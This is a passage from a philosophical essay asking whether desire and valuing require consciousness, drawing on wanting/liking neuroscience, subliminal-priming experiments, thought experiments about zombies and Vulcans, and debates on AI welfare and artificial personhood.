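Robinson and Berridge explain the drug studies with a distinction that Kent Berridge developed from experiments on rats. "Wanting" is the motivational pull of a reward or of something that signals a reward. "Liking" is the hedonic reaction to the reward itself. If the smell of her flatmate's tea draws Nora towards the kettle, that is "wanting", and her hedonic reaction to the first sip is "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it differs from wanting in the everyday sense. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation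 in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" can be conscious or unconscious and need not involve a conscious goal.

To measure "liking", experimenters put a taste directly into an animal's mouth and record its facial reactions. Rats, monkeys and human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. How much an animal eats is a worse measure, because eating also depends on how motivated it is to approach the food. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* makes this point and notes that intake and facial reactions sometimes diverge.

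In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues therefore expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. They used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but when sugar solution reached their mouths they licked their lips as normal rats do. They could still learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their "liking" for it.

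"Liking" depends on different and much smaller brain areas than "wanting" does. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several "hotspots" where local stimulation makes rats react more positively to sweetness, including ones in the nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires because the circuit for "liking" is small and fragile, while the one for "wanting" is large and robust.

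Studies in humans have found similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as healthy people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Robinson and Berridge think addiction makes people want a drug more while their pleasure from it stays the same or fades, because repeated use makes some people's dopamine systems over-react to anything associated with the drug, sometimes for years.

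These findings are good evidence that wanting something is different from enjoying it, but they are not yet evidence of wanting without feeling, because a craving is also a feeling. In the human studies, dopamine changed how much people reported wanting things, so they were evidently aware of the want. A follower of Heathwood can say that an addict feels attracted to the drug before taking it and gets little pleasure from it afterwards. The findings are harder for Smithies to explain, because he ties desire to how a person feels when imagining the thing. The rat experiments separate only two kinds of behaviour, pursuit and facial reaction.

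### Unseen faces and a soft drink

In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tried to change people's motivation without changing their mood. In the first of two studies, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, a happy, angry or neutral one appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. After eight flashes, the students could pour and drink as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked. They rated their mood either just before or just after drinking.

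The researchers estimated that the thirstier students drank an average of 46 millilitres after happy faces, 29 after neutral ones and 12 after angry ones. The faces had no reliable effect on how much the less thirsty students drank. Mood ratings did not follow the same pattern as drinking. On a scale from −5 to 5, the thirstier students averaged 1.70 after happy faces and 2.34 after angry ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction to the difference in drinking. In a further round, the students who had seen happy faces saw angry ones and vice versa, and there were no significant effects.

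In the second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink. Thirsty students said they wanted about another half a cup after happy faces, but only a sip or two after angry ones. Those who rated the drink immediately also offered more for a can of it after happy faces. Their answers to a 20-item mood questionnaire did not change, and they didn't find the drink any more delicious.

The second study weakens the case for an unconscious want. The thirsty students were asked how much they wanted to drink, and their answers changed. They didn't notice the faces, or perhaps some emotional reaction to them. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, took evidence of this kind to support unconscious "liking", while Robinson and Berridge cite the drink experiments as a case of unconscious "wanting". The ratings suggest that the students consciously wanted a drink, and that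 this want had grown stronger for reasons they didn't know about.

Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, ran a similar experiment with 50 students and partly replicated the result. Students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, again mainly when they were thirsty. The effect was smaller than in the earlier experiment. When the faces appeared for 10 milliseconds, students drank an average of 34 grams after happy faces and 27 grams after angry ones. Positive and negative words tended to have the opposite effect, which nobody had predicted. Mood ratings again did not change, but Winkielman and Gogolushko call any conclusion about unconscious emotion "tentative". They would want much larger samples before accepting that feelings did not change, and they think finer measures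 might detect a change.

### Unseen money

In 2007 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had people squeeze a handgrip for money. Before each squeeze they saw a picture of the coin at stake, sometimes so briefly that they couldn't say what it was. *Measuring anhedonia* reports that even then they put in more effort for larger sums. Liljeholm and O'Doherty (2012), in *Anything You Can Do, You Can Do Better*, add that activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose with the size of the reward people expected. The finding has held up fairly well. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes similar results with hidden pictures of food, and with a memory task in place of the handgrip.

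Hinze, Uslu and colleagues (2021) say in *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements* that such results suggest an "unconscious will". That seems too strong for the handgrip task. The experimenters had told participants that squeezing harder would win them more money, and presumably the participants wanted the money and knew they wanted it. The hidden coin affected how hard they pursued a goal they already had.

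In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues tested whether people could learn what to pursue from cues they never saw. Twenty participants lay in a scanner while unfamiliar symbols appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking patterns. After each symbol they could play safe or take a risk. One symbol meant that the risk would win £1, another that it would lose £1, and a third that it would change nothing. The experimenters told them to follow their intuition.

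The participants won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing throughout would have earned them about nothing. By the end they were choosing correctly 63% of the time. Afterwards they preferred the look of the winning symbols to the losing ones, though none recalled having seen either. In a separate test of whether they could tell if two masked symbols were the same or different, they were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers excluded two other people who could see parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts.

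Later attempts have had mixed results. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found the effect only when participants were attending to where the hidden cue appeared. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* (2021) found strong evidence that people had not learned from unseen stimuli, and left that condition out of its main analysis. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* also found no such learning, which it describes as replicating other recent results. Participants' hearts slowed after a wrong choice when they could see the stimuli, but responded no differently to wins and losses when they couldn't. It is therefore doubtful whether people can learn this way at all.

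The failures are compatible with Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to unconscious learning, because the learning process could be unconscious even if people have to see the cues. Success would not have helped opponents of the consciousness thesis much either, since the participants saw every win and loss and had a conscious reason to care whether they won or lost.

### What the participants may have felt

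All of these studies depend on a measure of awareness. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* distinguishes subjective measures, which rely on what people say they experienced, from objective ones, which test them, for example by asking which of two pictures they were just shown. Someone who says she saw nothing may still choose correctly more often than chance. Researchers do not agree on which kind of measure to use.

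Winkielman and colleagues used an objective test of whether students were aware of the faces. In the first study, the students chose correctly 51.6% of the time over 16 trials each, which is close to chance, although the data are also consistent with a true rate of about 55%. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* treats this test as critical to the argument. The test matters less for the question about feeling, because people can be aware of a face without being aware of its effect on them, or aware of the effect without being aware of the face. In the 2018 experiment, the faces appeared for 200 milliseconds for some students, long enough to be visible, and the effects on drinking and mood did not differ significantly from those of the hidden faces.

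There is no comparable test for whether someone has a feeling. The nearest thing is the morphine study, in which volunteers had to say what drug they had received, but a volunteer might have answered correctly because of a dry mouth rather than any pleasure. The mood scales are limited in a different way, because they measure how a person feels in general, whereas desire, according to affective theories, involves feeling drawn to a particular thing. A student might find the pitcher more inviting without being in a better mood.

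A defender of the consciousness thesis could go further and say that the participants had feelings they were unable to report. If phenomenal consciousness can occur without access consciousness, a faint pleasure might influence someone's behaviour without the person ever being able to report it. This possibility is hard to exclude. But a defender who relies on it would accept people's reports at face value only when they report feeling something, and no report of feeling nothing could then count as evidence against the thesis.

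### From people to creatures that never feel

Suppose that 3.75 milligrams of morphine really did produce no feeling. The volunteers had still used heroin for its effects, and they reported liking morphine at the highest dose. Smithies and Weiss could say that each volunteer had a standing desire for the drug, and that on some mornings this desire led them to act without any feeling. The result would refute only the view that a desire must be felt whenever it operates. It would not refute the weaker claim Kriegel found in Searle, that only beings capable of consciousness can have desires, because every volunteer was capable of consciousness.

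A better test would be a creature that has motives like ours but cannot feel. The closest real cases are rats whose forebrains have been surgically disconnected and infants born without most of the forebrain. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss induced by calorie restriction and bariatric surgery* reports that both make the characteristic faces in response to sweet tastes. Berridge and Robinson call this implicit "liking", but according to the same review, the faces suggest that areas below the forebrain help to produce the experience of pleasantness. Which interpretation people prefer will depend on where they already think consciousness comes from. Neither interpretation shows that the rats or infants want sugar, since making a face at its taste is different from trying to get it.

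Winkielman and Berridge (2004) suggest in *Unconscious emotion* that the systems behind basic positive and negative reactions evolved before the systems for conscious awareness. If so, some of our ancestors may have wanted things before any of them felt anything. But nobody knows when consciousness evolved. Someone who holds that wanting requires feeling could also reply that the early systems merely steered animals towards food, and that no animal wanted anything until some animals could feel.

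The experiments weaken one motive for the consciousness thesis, the idea that feeling is what moves us when we want something. If morphine can keep a person pressing a lever thousands of times with no noticeable feeling, something other than feeling must be able to motivate behaviour. Anyone who still thinks that wanting requires consciousness needs an argument that doesn't rest on how feeling affects behaviour, such as Smithies and Weiss's argument about reasons. And even if unfelt "wanting" counts as a kind of desire, it may fall well short of a value, since many of the people whose addictions Robinson and Berridge set out to explain sincerely want to quit.

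## Whether unconscious desires would matter morally

Suppose that Nora's zombie twin goes to make tea and finds the tin empty. It is hard to feel sorry for her, since by definition she feels nothing. This does not show that she never wanted tea, because she might want it and still lose nothing that matters when she goes without it. Even if beings without consciousness can have desires, it could still be true that only the desires of conscious beings count morally.

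People often treat intuitions about what matters morally as evidence about who can have desires. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, quotes an example from David DeGrazia, who imagines angels that are conscious but have no feelings and aim to do what is right. DeGrazia says that an angel has nothing at stake if it doesn't care emotionally whether it achieves its aims. In passing, he also doubts that "values" and "aims" are the right words for what the angel has. That doubt is about the angel's mind, and his moral claim that the angel has nothing at stake does not support it.

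Smithies makes a similar move more openly in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He notes that if motivation were enough for desire, zombies would have desires and might therefore matter morally, and he would rather give up that theory of desire than accept this. His case does not depend on this moral conviction, because he also has the separate argument about reasons and Radioman. But someone who shares only the conviction should conclude that any desires a zombie has don't count morally, and leave open whether it has any.

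### Three claims that conflict

The moral question is difficult because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. Satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it.
2. Beings that are not conscious can have desires.
3. Only sentient beings can benefit from anything.

"Sentient" here means capable of experiences that feel good or bad. If Nora's twin wants tea and gets it, the claim about satisfying desires implies that she benefits, but the claim about sentience implies that she doesn't.

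Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, points out that Peter Singer once held both of those claims, which would have required him to deny that unconscious beings have desires. Singer has since adopted hedonism, on which only pleasure and displeasure make a life better or worse in themselves, so he no longer thinks that satisfying a desire is good in itself. According to Smithies, Willem van der Deijl argues that we cannot explain why only conscious beings have welfare unless everything that is good for us in itself is a kind of experience, which also implies that satisfying a desire is not good in itself. A well-known drawback of this view is that a man whose friends and achievements were all simulated would be as well off as a man with the same experiences and real friends.

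Smithies keeps the claim about sentience and denies that unconscious beings have desires. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford instead accept that a being with no experience could benefit from getting what it wants. Smithies reports that Bradford finds no principled and plausible explanation of why welfare should require consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini agree with Kagan and Bradford. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites them for the idea that desires, or goods such as knowledge, could give a computer welfare without experience.

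One could also restrict the claim about satisfying desires. Perhaps getting what you want is good for you only if you are the kind of being for whom things can be good, and consciousness makes you that kind of being. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, favours a view like this, although he thinks neutral experiences are enough, without pleasure or pain.

### Frustration that nobody feels

Carruthers's own theory of consciousness led him to the question in *Sympathy and subjectivity*. On that theory, a mental state feels like something only if the creature can have thoughts about that state, and Carruthers thought that cats, dogs and sheep could not. In an earlier book he had tentatively inferred that sympathy for their pains is misplaced, but in this paper he argues that it can be appropriate.

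Carruthers starts from the idea that pain is bad because we don't want it. People on some kinds of morphine say their pain feels exactly as it did but no longer bothers them, and it is hard to see how such a pain harms them. On this view, the basic psychological harm is a frustrated desire. But Carruthers thinks a frustrated desire harms someone only if they know or believe it has failed. He imagines a woman who has commissioned a statue of her late husband and then leaves Earth forever on a rocket with no radio. Lightning destroys the statue, but he thinks the loss does her no harm because she will never find out. An animal could meet Carruthers's condition without any experience, by wanting to eat while registering that it is not eating.

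He invents Phenumb to test whether frustration also has to be felt. Phenumb sees colours, hears music and consciously wants things, but he feels no pleasure when he succeeds or disappointment when he fails. If he struggles towards a goal and fails, sympathy still seems appropriate, even though he isn't suffering.

Phenumb is conscious, however, so Carruthers needs a further step to extend the argument to the sheep. He finds only two differences between them that might matter: Phenumb has beliefs about his own desires, and he prefers some of those desires to others. Carruthers argues that neither difference matters. In his example, Mary is trying to stop smoking and craves a cigarette, but wishes not to give in. We can sympathise with her unsatisfied craving even though she has no higher-order wish to satisfy it.

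The list has only two differences because Carruthers assumes his own theory, which explains consciousness by thoughts about one's own states. Anyone who rejects that theory will add that Phenumb has experiences and the sheep, as Carruthers describes it, has none. The case is good evidence that a frustrated desire can matter without feelings of disappointment, but much weaker evidence that a desire can matter in a creature with no experiences.

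Carruthers also explains why we might be wrong to dismiss unfelt frustration. Imagining a mental state from the inside means imagining what it is like, so we can't do this for a state that isn't like anything. We may then mistake this limit on our imagination for a fact about what deserves sympathy. That could be why we don't feel sorry for Nora's twin.

### Emotions without experience

Mogensen thinks that Kagan and Bradford reach the right conclusion too quickly. If satisfying any desire were good for whoever had it, companies would probably have welfare, since we say that companies want things and several philosophers think they literally do. But as Mogensen remarks, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." He therefore restricts the claim, using the distinction drawn by Heathwood and Wayne Sumner between being attracted to something and merely being disposed to choose it. Suppose you leave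 the last slice of pizza because taking it would be rude. You did what you were most motivated to do, but you still gave something up, because the pizza attracted you and following etiquette didn't. On this view, satisfying a desire makes a person better off only if the desire is an attraction.

Mogensen says that attraction involves a positive emotion or some similar state, or at least a disposition to have one. He argues that this doesn't make consciousness necessary, because emotions can occur without being experienced. A driver fighting to control a skidding car may realise how terrified she was only when it stops and she sees her fingernails dug into the wheel. He also cites the experiments in which hidden faces changed how much thirsty students drank.

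This evidence is fairly weak. The driver may have felt her terror without attending to it, and Mogensen admits it is controversial to assume that we experience only what we attend to. The drink experiments don't rule out a faint feeling either. Even an unfelt emotion in a conscious person would not show that a being with no consciousness could have emotions. Mogensen asks only for "at least modest credence" in his view.

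Even if there are unfelt emotions, they might not matter morally. Mogensen tests this with Kagan's story about a planet of robots that make art, have friends and raise families. According to our best theory, they are not conscious. A scientist captures a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to continue, because the robots have preferences about their own lives and act on them. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but he thinks we are responding to the robots' emotions, since companies also have preferences and we don't mind breaking them up.

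Kriegel, whose reply Shepherd quotes, thinks the scientist harms nobody. He complains that words such as "desperately" and "angry" lead us to project feelings onto metal. Mogensen accepts that we may be unable to form a coherent picture of strong emotions in an unconscious robot, and gives the case only a little weight. Even that may be too much if Carruthers is right that we can imagine emotions from the inside only as felt, because a reader who sympathises with the mother is then probably imagining a robot that feels fear.

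The issue arises for insects as well as robots. When researchers repeatedly simulated a predator passing over fruit flies, the flies moved and hopped more, and took tens of seconds to calm down. An anti-anxiety drug made flies more likely to explore open spaces. If these responses are signs of emotion, Mogensen's view allows that flies might have desires that matter morally even if they feel nothing.

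### Vulcans and zombies

Chalmers separates consciousness from pleasure and pain by imagining Vulcans, a more extreme version of the *Star Trek* characters. They consciously see, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, joy or sadness. They may still work to advance science because they judge it important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

He is less protective of zombies. If a runaway trolley must kill either one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human. If it must kill either one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, he has no clear intuition. In practice he would kill the chicken, because he isn't certain that zombies don't matter, and if they do, killing a planet of them would be a moral disaster.

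Chalmers says that Vulcans plainly have desires, and he grants for the sake of argument that zombies do too. He supports the claim about Vulcans partly with the neuroscientific distinction between "wanting" and "liking". That distinction supports the claim less than he suggests, because a craving is itself a feeling. He explains the moral difference between Vulcans and zombies by suggesting that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. On this view, satisfied desires, knowledge and friendship can be good for a being only if it is conscious.

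Smithies, responding to an earlier version of the argument, doubts that our reactions to killing Vulcans show that Vulcans matter for their own sake, since it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save time on a commute. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human even if it affected nobody else.

Smithies's main objection concerns a creature he calls the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor having sensations and thoughts but is indifferent to all of them and to its own survival. Smithies thinks that nothing could be good or bad for the Blob, because a being's good has to connect with something it wants or likes. If motivation is enough for desire, Vulcans meet this condition, but so do zombies. If desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, neither meets it. He concludes that Chalmers cannot grant moral status to Vulcans while denying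 it to zombies.

Shepherd also thinks that anyone who grants Vulcans moral status is under pressure to grant it to zombies, but he is more inclined to grant it to both. He looks for something that makes Vulcans matter and that zombies lack. A rich conscious life doesn't seem to be enough, because adding neutral experiences gives a creature no more at stake than the Blob has. Being in touch with valuable things doesn't seem to require consciousness, since a zombie can apparently know that a painting is beautiful. Zombies also make plans and act on them. Luke Roelofs objects that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake because zombies claim feelings they don't have. Shepherd replies by imagining zombie Vulcans that don't mistakenly think they have feelings and that ask us only to respect their goals and plans.

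He thinks zombies may deserve a chance to pursue their plans even if nothing is good or bad for them. He does not claim that they have welfare, so his view is compatible with the claim that only sentient beings can benefit.

Neither argument shows that Chalmers contradicts himself. Consciousness could be necessary for desires to matter without being what makes them matter, just as a match needs oxygen to light but isn't struck by it. The complaint is that he doesn't explain why consciousness is necessary. Smithies's own explanation also ends with an unexplained claim, that feeling pleased about something is enough to give you a reason to pursue it. It isn't obvious why a Vulcan's judgement that science is worthwhile couldn't do the same. Smithies says a judgement can only pass on justification it gets from elsewhere. Chalmers answers that the same argument would threaten our beliefs about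 mathematics, and that the familiar replies to it there work equally well for beliefs about value.

Someone who thinks a zombie's desires matter morally need not think the same of a Vulcan's. Nora's zombie twin has states that do everything her emotions do, while a Vulcan may have no such states. If emotion is what matters and it needn't be felt, the twin's desires might count even though the Vulcan's might not. Mogensen accepts that the desires of a Vulcan with no trace of emotion might not count, though he allows that we might owe it respect for other reasons.

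### Welfare in machines

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Fifty of the participants estimated how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare with no capacity for experience. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points and an interquartile range of 28.4 points. Most were sceptical, but some gave much higher figures.

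Participants also estimated what share of all computer welfare in 2040 would belong to systems without experience, assuming digital minds exist by then. The 49 answers had a median of 2%, a mean of 17.7% and a standard deviation of 29.7 percentage points.

These figures are a poor guide to the strength of the arguments. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Many participants gave no reasons for these answers, and some said they had hardly thought about the matter. The answers also don't show which of the three conflicting claims the sceptics would give up. Someone might answer 10% because she doubts an unconscious computer could want anything, or because she thinks it could want things but not benefit from getting them.

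In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) proposes a way to avoid harming AI systems without settling whether they are conscious. He assumes that only sentient beings matter morally. Sentience requires both consciousness and valenced states, and researchers can investigate valence separately. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can answer no without knowing whether they experience anything. Similarly, an AI system without valenced states isn't sentient, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland recommends that developers avoid building systems with such states.

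Some people think that valence is essentially conscious. To accommodate them, McClelland rephrases the test so that researchers would look for states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. He expects ordinary research to make progress on this, but not on whether the system is conscious. He admits, though, that a language model might merely imitate valenced responses from its training data.

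The task may be harder than the comparison with sharks suggests. Biologists know which cells an animal needs for colour vision, but researchers have no agreed theory of what makes a state positive or negative. To say which of a machine's states would feel bad if it were conscious, they would need to know how feelings depend on functions, which is part of what makes consciousness hard to study. The proposal also depends on McClelland's moral assumption. If Chalmers is right, developers could follow the rule exactly and still build a Vulcan, a conscious system with goals of its own, which the rule would not protect.

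## Self-awareness: valuing, and knowing what one values

The arguments about Radioman, morphine and zombies were mostly about feeling, but the consciousness thesis also concerns self-awareness. A natural argument for that part is that when Nora sides with her sleep against her wish for tea, she apparently has to notice her own wants and choose between them. A creature that couldn't represent its own wants couldn't do this, so it might have desires but no values.

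Whether valuing requires self-awareness depends on what kind of attitude valuing is. An attitude to one's own desires requires at least some self-awareness, but an attitude to sleep, tea or other people may not.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that persons differ from other creatures in having a certain kind of attitude to their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. In Frankfurt's example, a physician who treats addicts wants to crave their drug so he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and may even make sure he can't.

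Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions. Someone has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and explained the difference with two addicts who both give in to their cravings every time. One hates his addiction and fights it because he wants to act on his desire to refrain. The other is a wanton, who may plan cleverly to get the drug and may also have some desire to refrain, but doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counted all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons.

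Frankfurt's subject was personhood and free will, but David Lewis used a similar structure to explain valuing itself in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He began with the rough definition that our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then argued that to value something is to desire to desire it, rather than to believe or judge that it is valuable.

Frankfurt's physician looks like a counterexample to Lewis, since he wants to desire the drug but doesn't value it. A defender of Lewis could answer that the physician wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, and that valuing something means wanting the desire for its own sake. A harder case is a man who wants to love opera simply because he would like to be that sort of person. Every performance bores him, and he is glad when the season ends. He wants to want opera, and he thinks it is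 valuable, but it would be odd to say that he already values it. The opening essay of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition* (2010) distinguishes valuing something from wanting it, wanting to want it and thinking it valuable, and the opera case is a reason to keep all of these apart.

Frankfurt's second-order volitions avoid this problem because, as he pointed out, nobody can coherently want a desire to move him to act unless he already has that desire. If valuing were a second-order volition, the opera-goer would have to start wanting to go to the opera before he could value going.

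On either account, someone who values a thing must represent her own desires, so self-awareness is necessary, but it need not be conscious. Frankfurt allowed that a person can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, or while sincerely believing that he doesn't. He added in a footnote that the same is true of second-order desires. An agent could therefore side with one of its desires against another without being aware of it. Worley requires more than this, since he says that values come from self-aware *experience*.

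### Judging what is worth doing

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) explained the difference between wanting and valuing without appealing to second-order desires. On his account, to value something is to think it good or worthwhile, and people can want things without thinking so. He imagined a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

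Watson applied this contrast to scruples as well as bodily urges. A man brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in his marriage. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about considering it. On Watson's view, the aversion comes only from the man's upbringing and, like the squash player's urge to hit someone, is not one of his values.

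Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would put forward, when calm and not self-deceived, as defining a "good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admitted that it is something of a fiction to say that most people have such an articulate view, but he thought that we all have longer-term aims, and principles we are willing to defend. He also thought that valuing brings some motivation with it. If someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value in the appropriate circumstances, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it.

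Watson's main objection to Frankfurt applies to cases like the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. It is not clear why this last desire should settle where he stands, since it is one more desire in the conflict and he could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. Adding a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that a person who identifies decisively with a desire leaves no room for further questions. Watson found this arbitrary, because if decisive commitment is what matters, the order of the desire is irrelevant and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

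The objection seems right, and it weakens the case for self-awareness. When Nora decides that sleep matters more than tea, she is thinking about sleep and tea. She will also want her craving not to determine what she does, but that want follows from her judgement and doesn't create it. Watson argued more generally that agents usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. Having an idea of a good life may still require some self-awareness, because a view about how to live is partly a view about how to live one's own life. But that is a different requirement from monitoring one's desires, and a person might meet it without much introspection.

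### Children, dogs and people with dementia

Frankfurt, Lewis and Watson can all explain why the unwilling addict doesn't value his drug. They have more trouble with creatures that rarely or never reflect. Watson wrote that "the Brutes", as we normally think of them, have only appetite and perhaps passion to move them, and no system of evaluations that could conflict with either.

Suppose a three-year-old gives her crying brother the toy she was playing with, and stays to see whether it helps. She seems to care about him for his own sake, and this guides what she does. That makes his happiness one of her values in the broad sense, even though she has never asked herself whether she wants to be the kind of person who shares. Frankfurt's description of wantons makes this easy to overlook, because a wanton doesn't care about his own will. But he may still care a great deal about other things.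 A dog that stays beside its sick owner may be in the same position, though it is harder to rule out that the dog is waiting to be fed.

One could reply that the girl merely desires her brother's happiness, and that valuing it would take something more. That is a reasonable use of the word. But if the something more is defined as an attitude to her own desires, then valuing requires self-awareness by definition, and we learn little about girls or dogs from the claim that it does. They may still have values in the broader sense.

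*Gary Watson*, a study guide from Oxford University Press, mentions the worry that Watson's account demands too much of children and of people with Alzheimer's disease. Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that people with Alzheimer's can go on valuing things after they lose their grasp of their lives as a whole. For example, a retired nurse might not know what year it is or be able to put the events of her life in order, but still insist on helping the other residents of her care home and feel ashamed when she has been short with one of them. This looks like more than a desire to help, because she treats her unkindness as a fault in herself and not just as an unsatisfied want.

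If Watson's definition requires a worked-out view of a good life, the nurse doesn't satisfy it, but neither do most healthy adults. She would satisfy a more generous reading that requires only principles one is willing to defend. The case is therefore better evidence against requiring a worked-out view of a good life than against Watson. The case also doesn't show that people can value things without any self-awareness, since shame involves awareness of oneself. It suggests that the requirement, if there is one, is modest. The nurse needs some sense of how she is behaving this afternoon, but she doesn't need to know how she came to be there.

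### Self-description without feeling

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether a being could have something close to values in Watson's sense and feel nothing. They start from John Rawls, who held that anyone with two "moral powers" counts as a full and equal member of society in matters of political justice. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in one's life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think that any current system has the two powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in.

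The capacity for a conception of the good is the closer of the two to valuing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an unfeeling system could form such a conception by composing a stable description of its values, goals and attachments, revise it by amending the description, and pursue it by being reliably disposed to act on it. Such a system would have a good deal of self-awareness, in the sense of representing itself and its aims. If they are right, the self-awareness that valuing may require can exist without feeling.

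One of their arguments is political. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite their philosophical disagreements, so that conception cannot include the disputed theory that desire requires experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this argument is correct but too quick. It also does little to settle whether desire requires experience, because Smithies and Weiss could be right that it does and still agree that a state shouldn't write their theory into its idea of a citizen.

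Their other argument concerns what the two powers are for. Rawls says that citizens must act *from* the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. He was contrasting committed citizens with people who follow the rules only while it suits them, though the phrase can sound like a requirement about inner motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that what matters is reliability, meaning how someone would behave if they could gain by cheating, and that this doesn't depend on how the commitment feels. They add that, as Kant observed, people can never be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to ask a machine for proof of its own. Researchers could at least test a machine in many situations and inspect its internal workings, which they can't do with a citizen.

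Reliability doesn't seem to be enough, however. Among the mechanisms that could make a system reliable, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include an internal monitor that blocks any action that breaks the rules. Consider a clerk whose accounting software stops every attempt to steal. He will never steal, however tempted he is, but honesty isn't what stops him. They could answer that the monitor belongs to the machine in a way that the software doesn't belong to the clerk, or that researchers should check whether the principles themselves motivate the system. The second answer is better. It tests what causes the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, and it still doesn't require feeling. So the clerk is a much bigger problem for their account of commitment than for their claim about sentience.

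They also consider the objection that a being without feelings can't have a conception of its own good, because it has no such good. They reply with the example of an artist who cares only about her work and not about whether she is happy. Her conception of the good isn't about feelings, but she does have feelings, so the example doesn't show that a being without them could have such a conception. To show that, they rely on theories of welfare that don't require experience, which are as disputed as the theories that do. Their treatment of attachment is more persuasive. Rawls says that a conception of the good includes affection for other people. They reply that valuing other people is more than having warm feelings towards them, and that a firm disposition to give weight to how others fare could play the same role.

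### Mistakes about one's own choices

The best-known evidence for the opacity thesis, that part of an agent's values may be hidden even from the agent, is choice blindness, which Petter Johansson and colleagues described in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had picked that face. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm took an experiment of this type to support the claim that humans don't know their values. Muehlhauser and Helm added that our knowledge of our own desires is like our knowledge of other people's, "inferred and often wrong".

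That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. A person who explains a choice she never made is not reporting what caused it. But a slight preference between two strangers' faces is not much like a value, and she may have had no settled preference to be wrong about. The opacity thesis is that a value exists and the agent can't find it, but choice blindness is equally good evidence that, in some cases, there was no value to find. The thesis would have stronger support if people failed to notice a swap that went against something they had cared about for years.

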